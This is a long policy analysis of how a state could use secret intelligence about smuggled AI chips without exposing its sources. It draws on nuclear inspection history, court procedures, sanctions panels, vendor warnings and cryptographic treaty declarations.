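Without the building to inspect, the agency took until May 2011 to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor. In 2024, some 17 years after the bombing, inspectors took samples at the related sites and found uranium particles at one of them. Chip inspectors couldn't expect to find evidence so long afterward.

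Because the tip came late, inspectors had to try to identify a building that no longer existed. An earlier tip might not have helped, since Syria could have refused access as North Korea had. But the reactor would still have been standing, and Syria would have found a refusal hard to explain.

### The Iranian archive

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and cut open its safes. They took 55,000 pages and 183 discs that held another 55,000 files, according to the American think tank FDD (2019). American and British intelligence officials have said the files are genuine.

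Israel could share this material much more freely than most intelligence. Iran would soon discover the theft and could work out which files were missing, so sharing copies would reveal little more about the operation. Israel still had reason to keep secret how it had found the warehouse and who had helped.

The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of the files on television in April, and Israel gave the material to the IAEA. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the agency had not asked Iran a single question about the material. He also named another warehouse, in the Turquzabad district. Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, replied that the agency took no information at face value and sent inspectors only when they were needed.

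Inspectors visited Turquzabad in February 2019. Commercial satellite images suggested that Iran had removed shipping containers from the site the previous summer, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Netanyahu's speech had put pressure on the agency, but it also made it harder for inspectors to appear independent of Israel.

The agency then asked to visit two more sites. Its reports did not mention the archive, and Iran replied that papers from intelligence services gave the agency no right to enter. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to let inspectors in. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and seven members abstained. According to Maslov and Ustinov, this was the first time in almost ten years that the Board had needed a vote to pass a resolution on such a matter. Inspectors visited the sites that August and September and found uranium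 particles at both.

These finds are the best demonstration that an inspectorate can use stolen documents to obtain stronger evidence. Iran could call the archive a forgery, but a forger couldn't easily have put uranium in the ground at sites Iran controlled. In May 2025 the agency concluded that the three sites, and a fourth that Iran had demolished years before, had been connected with an undeclared nuclear programme.

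The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Rauf denies that the agency's report was the basis for the attack. Even so, a government that sees an attack follow a finding of breach may be less willing to admit inspectors.

### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC

UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq in the 1990s, depended heavily on governments. They lent it many of its inspectors, and the United States flew U-2 aircraft over Iraq on its behalf. In return, some of those governments learned a good deal about Iraq.

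Iraqi security forces often moved documents and equipment just before inspectors arrived. To find out how, UNSCOM began intercepting the forces' radio conversations, with help from several intelligence services. In 1998 the United States installed a more automated system and took over much of the work. The recordings went to American analysts, and UNSCOM reportedly received only part of what they learned.

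UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi sites, with radio relays to send the pictures to Baghdad. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in this equipment and used them for about three years to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. Much of what the antennas picked up had nothing to do with banned weapons. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's last chairman, denied approving any use of the commission for a country's own spying.

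The inspectors had already left Iraq when the reports appeared. They withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. But Iraq had been calling them spies for years, and the reports gave it evidence. Governments that had defended UNSCOM found it hard to argue for its return. The Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, and Iraq admitted no weapons inspectors from either commission until November 2002.

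Blix tried to avoid the same trouble when he ran UNMOVIC. The UN employed his inspectors and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue, so they were not on loan from defence ministries. He appointed one officer to deal with intelligence services. The services could suggest sites to inspect, but UNMOVIC would not collect intelligence for them in return.

UNMOVIC inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq in less than four months. Blix later said that tips had led to finds in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. The tips were poor mainly because Iraq no longer had the weapons. UNMOVIC's independence did not improve the tips, but it helped Blix say publicly that inspectors were finding very little.

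In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not told UNMOVIC about 21 of the 105 sites in Iraq it had considered most suspicious before the war, although American officials had said publicly that inspectors were getting all the best information. An inspectorate can refuse to pass intelligence out, but it can't check how much a government has held back.

### What a chip inspectorate would need

The inspectorate most urgently needs trustworthy staff, and few of them should see the intelligence. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). With 50 readers it is 64%. Blix wanted two such readers at the IAEA and used one at UNMOVIC. Two or three is probably better than one, because a single officer could suppress an inconvenient tip without anybody noticing. The inspectorate should hire and pay these officers itself.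 It could let member states object to a candidate on security grounds, but if each state had a veto, State B could reject every competent investigator.

Inspectors would also need their own ways to check a tip. They could compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and buy their own satellite images. The Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009) went further and proposed a full intelligence office for the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson doubt that states would allow this, because the organisation could then spy on any of its members.

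The IAEA usually asks the accused state for an explanation before it inspects. A chip inspectorate would have to work differently, because State B could move the chips out of the building before it replied. The inspectorate should be able to arrive at the site without first questioning State B. It could still check the tip beforehand, as long as it used records and images that State B wouldn't see it consulting.

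The inspectorate should receive intelligence from member states but not pass any back. An inspector walking through a data centre could learn a lot about State B's hardware and perhaps about the models it trains, and State A would very much like to know about both. State A also has a legitimate need to know whether the sales manager was right. The inspectorate could meet that need by sending all member states the same short finding at the same time. State B should be able to examine any monitoring equipment before inspectors install it, which would make it harder to conceal antennas like those hidden in Iraq.

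The accused's right to reply is the most difficult condition. Jenkins reports in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* that two former IAEA officials, Rauf and Robert Kelley, called the lack of a transparent process a structural weakness of the agency. Russia has proposed that the agency use a tip, whether to plan inspections or to reach conclusions, only if it is ready to defend the information in open discussion. That rule would be reasonable for conclusions, but applying it to planning would exclude the tips that States A and B would share only in secret.

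A better rule would let inspectors use secret evidence to decide where to look, but require them to base any finding on evidence that the accused can see and answer. State A could then label each item when it hands it over:

| State A's evidence | What inspectors receive | What they may show State B |
|---|---|---|
| The sales manager's report | The address and "at least 25,000 chips" | The address, when they arrive |
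| Trackers | Nothing beyond the address | Nothing |
| Intercepted messages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Commercial satellite images | Full copies | Full copies |
| The server maker's list of serial numbers | The full list | Any numbers they rely on in a finding |

Inspectors don't need to know about the sales manager who gave the tip. If they find 40,000 chips, State B can dispute the count and offer an explanation without seeing the tip. But if they go straight to the right building, State B will infer that somebody talked, unless the inspectors also visit other buildings as cover.

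This rule doesn't settle what to do if State B refuses to let inspectors in, as North Korea did. The inspectorate could then neither disclose the tip nor enter the building. It could report the refusal, which everybody can see, and leave governments to decide what it means, but it could not yet conclude that the chips exist.

State A could not set any of this up in the week it learned about Canal Street. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones, and recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with powers that states can expand later. The IAEA's Board approved the agency's rules for protecting confidential information in 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded.

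## Passing evidence through courts, sanctions panels, companies and opposition groups

Without a chip inspectorate, State A would need somebody else to act on its evidence. It could prosecute the smugglers, brief a panel that monitors sanctions, warn the company that supplied the chips, or give the chips' location to an exile group that opposes State B's government. A court needs far more evidence than an exile group does, but its verdict convinces far more people.

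| Route | Who learns the source | Who vouches for the claim | What the accused may see | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Prosecutors, the judge and sometimes defence lawyers with security clearances | Prosecutors, then the judge or jury | Everything the jury sees | The government gives up the case to protect the source |
| Sanctions panel | A few experts, if the state tells them | The panel | Written questions, then the published report | A hostile government blocks or closes the panel |
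| Chip vendor | Nobody, if the warning only names a customer | Nobody in public | A refused order or an audit | The vendor keeps selling, or an employee warns the buyer |
| Opposition group | Nobody, if the group gets only an address | The group | The announcement | Few people believe it |

### Secret evidence in a criminal court

A court is useful only if State A can arrest somebody. It can't arrest State B's officials, but it could arrest a broker who arranged the shipments if the broker changed planes in State A. Convicting the broker would establish that somebody smuggled the chips, but not that State B's government knew or that the chips are still on Canal Street.

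The United States handles secrets in criminal trials under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. Congress passed it to prevent "graymail", in which defendants threatened to reveal secrets in open court unless prosecutors dropped the charges. While the two sides exchange evidence before trial, prosecutors can ask the judge to let them withhold classified documents from the defence or hand over summaries instead. They can make this request to the judge alone. If the defence wants to use classified information at the trial itself, the Act sets out further steps:

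1. Notice. The defendant tells the court and the prosecutors in writing, before the trial, which classified information the defence expects to reveal. A defendant who doesn't do this may lose the right to use it.
2. Closed hearing. The judge decides which items are relevant and admissible. The public stays out if the Attorney General certifies that an open hearing could reveal secrets.
3. Substituted summary. Prosecutors can offer a summary of an item, or a statement that admits the facts it would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence.
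4. Dismissal. If no substitute is fair, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the case, but can choose something milder, such as dropping some of the charges or excluding a witness.

Prosecutors can appeal against an unfavourable ruling before the trial continues.

A judge can dismiss a prosecution if the government refuses to release classified facts that the defence needs. Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, was charged with lying to investigators about the Iran-Contra affair. The judge ruled that his defence needed certain classified facts, including the locations of CIA stations. Attorney General Richard Thornburgh refused to release them, and the judge dismissed the case in November 1989. The prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, complained that some of the withheld facts were already widely known.

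The Act doesn't let prosecutors convict a defendant with secrets they have kept from him. In the terrorism trial of Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, the jury read complete versions of two messages that the defendant had seen only in edited form. An appeals court ruled in 2008 that this was wrong, although it upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong. State A therefore couldn't show the intercepted messages to a jury without also showing them to the broker.

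Informants who took part in the crime are especially hard to keep out of court. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not withhold the name of an informer who had been the only other participant in a drug deal. The sales manager could be in a similar position. Suppose the broker claims that somebody at the distributor said the sale was legal. Prosecutors could offer to admit that an employee had said so, but the broker's lawyers would want to ask that employee what else the broker had heard. If the judge thought the lawyers needed to ask, State A would have to produce the manager or risk losing the case.

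### Rebuilding the case from open evidence

Prosecutors can avoid most of these problems by never using the secret evidence in court. Investigators treat it as a lead and collect the same facts again from sources they can show, a practice American agents call parallel construction. For example, if the sales manager supplied the container numbers for a shipment, customs officers could open those containers in what looked like a routine check, and the official case file would begin with that check.

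In August 2013, Reuters described how this worked in American drug cases. A unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on leads from intercepts, informants and a database of telephone records. Agents had written instructions to leave the unit out of their reports and testimony. A former agent said the unit would tell agents to look for a particular vehicle at a particular truck stop, and they would then ask the state police to find an excuse to pull it over. Officials defended the technique as legal and long established.

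Human Rights Watch objected in *Dark Side* (2018) that this conceals from the defence how the case began. American courts can exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search, but a defendant who doesn't know about the search can't ask them to. The original intelligence might also help the defendant. If the sales manager had told State A that the broker believed the buyer was legitimate, the broker's lawyers ought to be told, but even the prosecutors might not know about it.

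Rules that require disclosure don't always prevent this. American prosecutors must notify defendants when they use evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance. In 2012 the government's lawyer assured the Supreme Court that defendants would receive this notice in cases that began with a warrantless surveillance programme. Prosecutors had not been giving it, and first did so in October 2013, five years after Congress authorised the programme.

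Defenders of the practice can reply that police have always protected tipsters, and that the defence can still challenge everything the jury sees. This reasonably answers doubts about the evidence's accuracy, but it doesn't help a defendant whose case began with an illegal search. State A could tell the judge in secret how the investigation started, which would expose the source to only one more person, and let the judge decide whether the defence needs to know.

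A rebuilt case can also look too lucky. Suppose a ship carries 100 containers, three of which hold smuggled servers. If customs officers open five and find all three, State B's officers can work out that this would happen by chance only about once in 16,000 attempts. Opening 50 containers would raise the chance to 12%, which is much easier to believe, but it would delay 47 containers that hold no smuggled servers.

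### The UN panel on North Korea

A sanctions panel can publish a finding without anyone being arrested. In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel, which later had eight experts, to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. Governments could give evidence on condition that the panel didn't name them, so its reports often attributed a photograph or an allegation only to "a Member State". The experts sometimes knew little more than their readers, because a government could show them a picture without explaining how it was obtained.

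The panel had to check what it received before repeating it. In 2006, a Security Council working group had recommended that experts on such panels rely on verified documents and, where possible, their own observations, corroborate claims with independent sources, and give the people and governments they accused a chance to answer. The experts inspected seized cargo, compared ship movements with satellite images, and wrote to companies for records. The accused could see the panel's questions and its published findings, but had no right to see the original intelligence.

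A 2018 dispute over oil shows the limits of evidence from unnamed sources. The Security Council had limited North Korea's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. In July the United States told the committee that oversaw the panel that tankers had made 89 illegal deliveries between January and May. The United States didn't know how full the tankers were. Photographs could show a hose between two tankers, but not how much oil went through it. At 90% full the tankers would have carried about 1.37 million barrels, and at one third full about 507,000, barely above the limit. Russia and China asked for more details and stopped the committee from declaring that North Korea had reached the limit.

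The panel also had trouble keeping secrets. In 2017 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into one expert's computer. According to an internal warning, the hackers sent a personalised message that showed detailed knowledge of the panel's investigations and working methods. If State A had told the experts about the sales manager, the hackers might have read that too.

Some of the governments under investigation had influence over the panel. China's expert refused to sign the 2011 report, and China blocked its publication, though it leaked. In 2018 the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report. Corroborating the evidence did little to prevent this, because the governments' objections were not mainly about its quality.

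The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel closed at the end of April, though the sanctions are still in force. Russia had wanted the sanctions to have an end date. The panel had also been investigating suspicions that Russia was buying North Korean weapons to use against Ukraine. Shortly before it closed, three of its members reported that missile debris they had examined in Kharkiv came from a North Korean ballistic missile.

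In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel of experts on North Korea sanctions. Its first report, in May 2025, estimated that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. Its second report, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

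Russia can't veto the team, and members can publish intelligence without the agreement of a Russian or Chinese expert. But every member is an American ally or close partner, so the team's agreement is weaker support for the evidence than the panel's was. North Korea rejected the team as unlawful. The team's report that North Korean troops had fought for Russia was easy to believe, because both countries had admitted it the month before. Its estimate of nine million rounds is harder for outsiders to check, because much of the evidence comes from members' own intelligence.

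State A could probably set up a similar team for chips within months, because it wouldn't need a treaty. It should invite at least one government friendly with State B, even if that slows the reports, because that government's signature would persuade people whom State A's allies can't.

### Warning the company that supplied the chips

If State A mainly wants to stop the next shipment, it may not need to convince another government. It could give a chip vendor the name of a suspicious customer without saying how it knows. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) explains the formal version in the United States, an "is informed" letter in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer.

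A warning also changes the vendor's legal position. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, summarised the American rules in a letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). If a company sees unexplained warning signs and goes ahead with a sale, regulators may treat it as having known about the violation. Deliberately ignoring the signs can increase the penalty.

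Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor would earn $1 billion from State B's 5,000 servers and would pay a $5 billion penalty if prosecutors proved that it knew where they were going. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected penalty is $250 million and the sale looks attractive. If a written warning raises the chance to 50%, the expected penalty is $2.5 billion, more than the vendor would earn.

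The vendor can then refuse new orders and spare parts, or ask the customer to show it the servers it has already bought. An audit may give the vendor its own reason to act. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). A customer given that explanation can't tell whether a government also gave the vendor information.

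### The Thailand-route case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China through Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. The stated buyer was a Thai company. In January 2024 one defendant asked the server maker to add the other two to an email discussion about a compliance review. The server maker replied that one of their companies was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email.

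The chip designer then could not verify the Thai buyer, and the sale fell through. In April one of the defendants allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company, again without success. The charges are allegations, and the court presumes the three men innocent.

The official announcement doesn't identify the two companies or the source of the tip, and published accounts disagree about the source. *'Do Not Mention China'* (Lucas 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, which draws on a copy of the court papers, describes an anonymous email to the Commerce Department in early 2024 with screenshots of the defendants' messages. CRN gives much more detail, so its version seems better supported. Both could be right if the companies also contacted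 the authorities, or if the anonymous sender worked for one of them.

If CRN is right, the court papers also exposed something about the source, because the defendants could list everyone who had received the emails in the screenshots, just as State B's officers would list everyone who had seen the serial numbers. Prosecutors did not have to rely solely on the anonymous sender. According to CRN, border officers took one defendant's phone at Newark airport in February 2026 and found a group chat about the purchases. This was a more open kind of rebuilt case, because prosecutors used new evidence without hiding the tip.

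Nvidia told CRN that the case proved its checks worked, since the men never received any chips. That is fair for these orders, but the server maker told the buyers in its email which details had aroused suspicion. Prosecutors say that less than two months later, one defendant told another to remove every mention of China from a message to potential partners. A vendor that wants to help investigators should probably say only that its review is taking longer than usual.

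### When the vendor is a poor ally

Other vendors may be less helpful, because they lose a sale whenever they refuse an order. As Warren pointed out, Huang claimed in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", while prosecutors were bringing one smuggling case after another. By December 2026 he accepted that smuggling was happening, but said it occurred further down the supply chain. Asked about the final users, he replied that "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

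That answer describes a real difficulty, but it also suits Nvidia. Gioino reports that, according to House Republicans, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. The Justice Department says it has no evidence of wrongdoing by either, but a vendor that has done nothing wrong can still be poor at investigating. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) calls the case in the March 2026 server indictment, in which staff linked to a manufacturer allegedly deceived its compliance team, "a clear failure of industry self-policing".

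Even a vendor that acts promptly controls only its own sales. Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed without receiving an "is informed" letter, but Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). State A would therefore have to warn several server makers and distributors, and each warning would increase the risk of a leak.

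Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help identify and locate its chips, but acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it. State B would presumably not accept it.

The vendor may also employ someone who is helping the buyer. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a group that reportedly included a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, who had allegedly helped forge documents to hide server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Huang also told senators that employees at one systems maker were working to divert computers to China, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia CEO Tells Senators Computers With Its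 Chips Are Being Smuggled* (2026). If one of these people had seen a government warning, they could have told the buyer the same day.

State A can limit the damage from a leak by giving the vendor a list of 20 distributors to audit, only one of which it suspects. An employee who leaked the list would reveal that State A was worried about smuggling, but not which distributor had an informant. The other 19 audits would cost money and annoy honest customers, though they might also uncover smuggling.

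Stopping sales to a whole region would conceal even more. In November 2026 Nvidia told server makers including Dell and Supermicro to suspend deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The most likely reason is a new American rule that month, which McGuire describes as requiring licences for exports to several countries in the region. No customer could have concluded from the freeze that somebody had informed on them, but every lawful buyer in the region had to wait.

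A written warning may later become public. In December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Commerce Department for a list of all the "is informed" letters it had issued since January 2025. Scott also said at the hearing that Nvidia would have to preserve all related records (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress has good reason to ask whether officials warned Nvidia, but publishing the full list would reveal to every customer on it when the government became suspicious.

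A more basic limitation of the vendor route for State A is that State B already has the 40,000 chips, and no supplier can take them back. A vendor could make it harder for State B to repair them or buy more, but it probably wouldn't tell other governments that State B had broken a treaty.

### How an exile group revealed Natanz

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The council is the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government. The council also named companies it said were fronts for the projects. It was right about both locations, but it described Natanz as a nuclear fuel production plant, when Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant there.

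Many people have suspected that an intelligence service, probably Israel's, gave the group this information. The evidence for this is fairly good:

- Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah, told Connie Bruck of the *New Yorker* in 2006 that a "friendly government" had offered the information to more than one opposition group. It did not want to be the public source, because people would receive the news differently if it came from an opposition group.
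- Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA at the time, told the journalist Seymour Hersh of being informed that it came from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.
- American intelligence agencies had reportedly been watching Natanz before the announcement, so at least one foreign service already knew about the site.

None of this is conclusive. Ahy worked for a rival of the Mujahedin-e Khalq and had a reason to belittle its achievement. ElBaradei was repeating someone else's claim. The group credited its own network inside Iran, and local informants might have supplied the names of front companies. Its mistake about Natanz counts slightly against the Israeli theory, since a service that knew about the site would probably have known what it was for. But the service might have left that out deliberately, or the group might have garbled it. It still seems more likely than not that a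 foreign government helped.

If so, the arrangement made the disclosure a good deal harder to trace to that government. Iranian counterintelligence officers had to consider the group's own contacts in Iran, as well as foreign spies and satellites, as possible sources. A government that uses such a messenger can also refuse to comment without looking evasive, because nobody has proved that it was involved.

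The same messenger had little credibility. The United States had listed the Mujahedin-e Khalq as a terrorist organisation since 1997, and the group had an interest in making Iran look dangerous. Suppose an exile group would announce a secret site 50% of the time when one existed and 40% of the time when none did. If an outside government had put the chance of a secret site at 20%, the announcement would raise its estimate to only 24%. The group's later record was mixed. In 2015 it announced another secret nuclear site near Tehran and released a photograph that it said showed a heavy door there, but outside analysts traced the picture to an Iranian safe company's website.

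People came to believe the claim about Natanz because others could check it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, bought commercial satellite images and in December 2002 identified the site as a probable enrichment plant. ElBaradei visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges, next to underground halls large enough for tens of thousands.

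That visit came 191 days after the press conference. Iran could not move the halls, whereas State B could empty the building on Canal Street in 100 hours. An exile group would therefore be a poor way to disclose the address unless inspectors were ready to go in the same day. State A also could not control what the group added to the evidence, and State B might arrest the group's supporters in State B for a leak they knew nothing about.

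State A could instead give the tip to independent satellite analysts. They would be more credible than exiles and could publish images that anyone could check. But they might ask where the tip came from and include the answer in their report.

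## Treaty rules that would expose fewer sources

Courts, sanctions panels and exile groups are substitutes for treaty rules on secret evidence. If States A and B were still negotiating their treaty, State A could ask for rules that let it act on a tip without revealing the source. State B could use the same rules against State A, which is probably the best reason to expect State B to consider them.

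### What the draft agreements provide

Proposals for AI agreements mostly focus on protecting the inspected state's secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state that opens its data centres to prove compliance may become less secure. State A has the opposite problem because, as the accuser, it has to disclose evidence.

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist, but a narrower treaty could borrow their rules on chips. Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s,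 and would update its register at least every 90 days. A technical body would receive declarations and tips, and an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would approve inspections.

| Subject | What the draft provides | Difficulty for State A |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The technical body must protect state secrets | It must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China |
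| Whistleblowers | Anonymous channels, asylum and a ban on retaliation | The council needs consensus to act against a government that retaliates |
| Challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country | The council needs "credible information" and consensus |
| National monitoring | No interference and no deliberate concealment | The rule does not mention informants |

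If States A and B were the two council members and State A gave the technical body the sales manager's report, the first of these rules would require the body to hand it to State B, putting the manager at serious risk. Another clause requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but the draft doesn't make clear which rule prevails. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this result, since they want intelligence services to feel that sharing carries minimal risk.

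An exception for tips would fix this problem. Intelligence agencies commonly share material on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without the supplier's permission, and Scher and colleagues mention this practice as a model for protecting research secrets. Applying the same condition to tips would protect all three of State A's sources. State B would object to secret accusations, so the exception should apply only when tips are used to decide where to inspect.

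The consensus rule is harder to fix. State B could veto an inspection of Canal Street after learning the address from the request. Even if it agreed, the 24 hours would start only after the vote. A separate dispute procedure gives the accused state five days to explain itself, which is longer than the 100 hours State B needs to empty the building.

These gaps matter because other methods are unlikely to find a hidden site. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) compared 28 ways to check limits on AI research and judged that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against secret projects.

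### Sealed declarations

A state may refuse to declare its sites because the list would help an attacker. North Korea, for example, might see a full list of its nuclear sites as a target list for the United States. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start but reveal it one entry at a time.

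Suppose State B has eight large buildings, and Canal Street is Building 6. It would seal its declaration like this:

1. It writes an entry for every building, such as "Building 5: 12,000 chips" or "Building 6: none", and adds a different long random number to each.
2. It computes a hash of each entry, the same kind of short code that State A could use to seal a prediction.
3. It joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two, and then one.
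4. It publishes only the final hash.

State B reveals the entry for Building 6 and three hashes: one for Building 5, one for Buildings 7 and 8 together, and one for Buildings 1 to 4 together. State A hashes the entry, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the published one. State B can't alter an entry after publishing the hash, because any change would produce a different final hash. State A learns nothing about the other seven buildings, because the random numbers stop it from guessing their entries.

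The method works for much longer lists, since doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to each proof. Philippe and colleagues gave an entry to each of 151,200 grid points across North Korea, spaced less than two kilometres apart, although they expected only 100 to 200 sites. A city would need a finer grid. Covering a country of 500,000 square kilometres with squares 100 metres wide would require 50 million entries and 26 hashes per proof.

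The empty entries make the list useful to State A. It can name Canal Street without giving any evidence, and State B must then either refuse or show the "none" it wrote there months earlier. Under the North Korean proposal, a site missing from the list would get a special inspection. If the site was on the list, the two sides would plan a later visit to check the entry. State A could start with buildings it knows from commercial images, which would test State B's honesty without risking a secret source.

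The hashes prove that State B hasn't changed its sealed list, but the list could have been incomplete from the start. A site that State B left out stays hidden unless somebody asks about it. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives a state good reason to declare everything. The strength of that reason depends on how likely State B thinks it is that a rival knows about the site.

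Asking for a sealed entry also reveals an interest in it, and State B could start moving the chips the same day. State A would be safer with an open register like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, because it could look up Canal Street without telling anyone. Sealing protects State B's secrets but puts some of State A's at risk, so it is worth accepting mainly when State B would refuse an open register.

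In principle, State A could conceal its choice with oblivious transfer, a cryptographic technique for reading one entry in a list without showing the list's owner which one. Philippe and colleagues don't include this technique, and State B could defeat it by corrupting only the entry for Canal Street and waiting to see whether State A complained.

Chips also move more often than missile bases. The North Korean plan assumed the country would freeze its weapons in place. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) goes further by linking each new sealed entry to the previous one, so that inspectors can follow a single warhead over time. It also combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither country has to trust the other's. A chip treaty could use the same scheme to track batches of servers.

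State B would probably object that a rival could uncover its whole list by asking about one square after another. State B might demand a limit of 20 requests a year, but State A would then save its requests for places it seriously suspected, so each request would reveal more about State A's suspicions.

### Hiding a tip among random inspections

If inspectors also visit buildings at random, State B can't be sure that a visit to Canal Street was a cued inspection, meaning one prompted by intelligence. Its uncertainty depends on how often inspectors make random visits.

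Suppose State B thinks there is a 30% chance that State A knows about the building, and that State A would certainly have it inspected if so. If State A doesn't know, inspectors reach the building only by luck, with probability r. After a visit, State B should therefore estimate the chance that State A knew as

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × r).

If State B has 1,100 buildings that could hold the chips, the results are:

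| Random visits a year | Share of buildings visited (r) | State B's estimate that State A knew |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8% | 96% |
| 55 | 5% | 90% |
| 220 | 20% | 68% |
| 550 | 50% | 46% |
| 1,100 | 100% | 30% |

Twenty random visits would therefore do almost nothing to hide a source. Even with 220 visits, State B would think it more likely than not that someone had leaked information, and most counterintelligence services would investigate on much weaker grounds. Inspectors would have to visit about 43% of the buildings each year to bring State B's estimate of the probability of a leak down to 50%.

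Inspecting at this pace would be expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates surprise inspections as possible today but labour-intensive. The pace is still feasible, since UN inspectors (UNMOVIC) worked faster than this in Iraq.

A shorter list of candidate buildings takes fewer visits to cover. If only 100 buildings have enough electricity and cooling for a large cluster, 20 visits cover 20% of them. The treaty could even require a visit to every building that gains a large new power connection. State B would then learn nothing from a visit to Canal Street, so its estimate would stay at 30%. But State B could avoid the rule by splitting the chips among eight smaller buildings. The two sides should agree on the criteria for the list before any tip arrives, because a list drawn up afterward might point to the source.

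Random visits can also find chips without help from any source. If inspectors visit 20% of the buildings each year, they have a 49% chance of reaching a particular hidden site within three years (1 − 0.8³). If they visit 1.8% each year, the chance is about 5%.

The cover becomes less effective with repeated use. If State B has two hidden sites and inspectors visit both in the same year, its estimate rises from 68% to 91%, assuming that State A knows about both sites or neither. Timing can also reveal a tip. A visit the week after the servers arrive looks suspicious, so inspectors should add Canal Street to the next monthly batch, even though the chips might leave before then.

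State B would want proof that the draw was fair. A public lottery would provide it, but inspectors couldn't then add a site. The treaty should instead state openly that inspectors choose some of the sites themselves and don't have to say which ones they chose. That would protect the sales manager and the trackers a little, because both revealed the address.

Random requests could also hide the fact that a source had supplied serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a new method that requires buyers to return chips at short notice. If the sales manager had supplied serial numbers, inspectors could include a few of them in a larger random sample and ask the buyer named in the paperwork to return those chips. A buyer whose chips were really on Canal Street would struggle to return them in time. Honest buyers would object to losing working chips, so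 the samples would have to be small.

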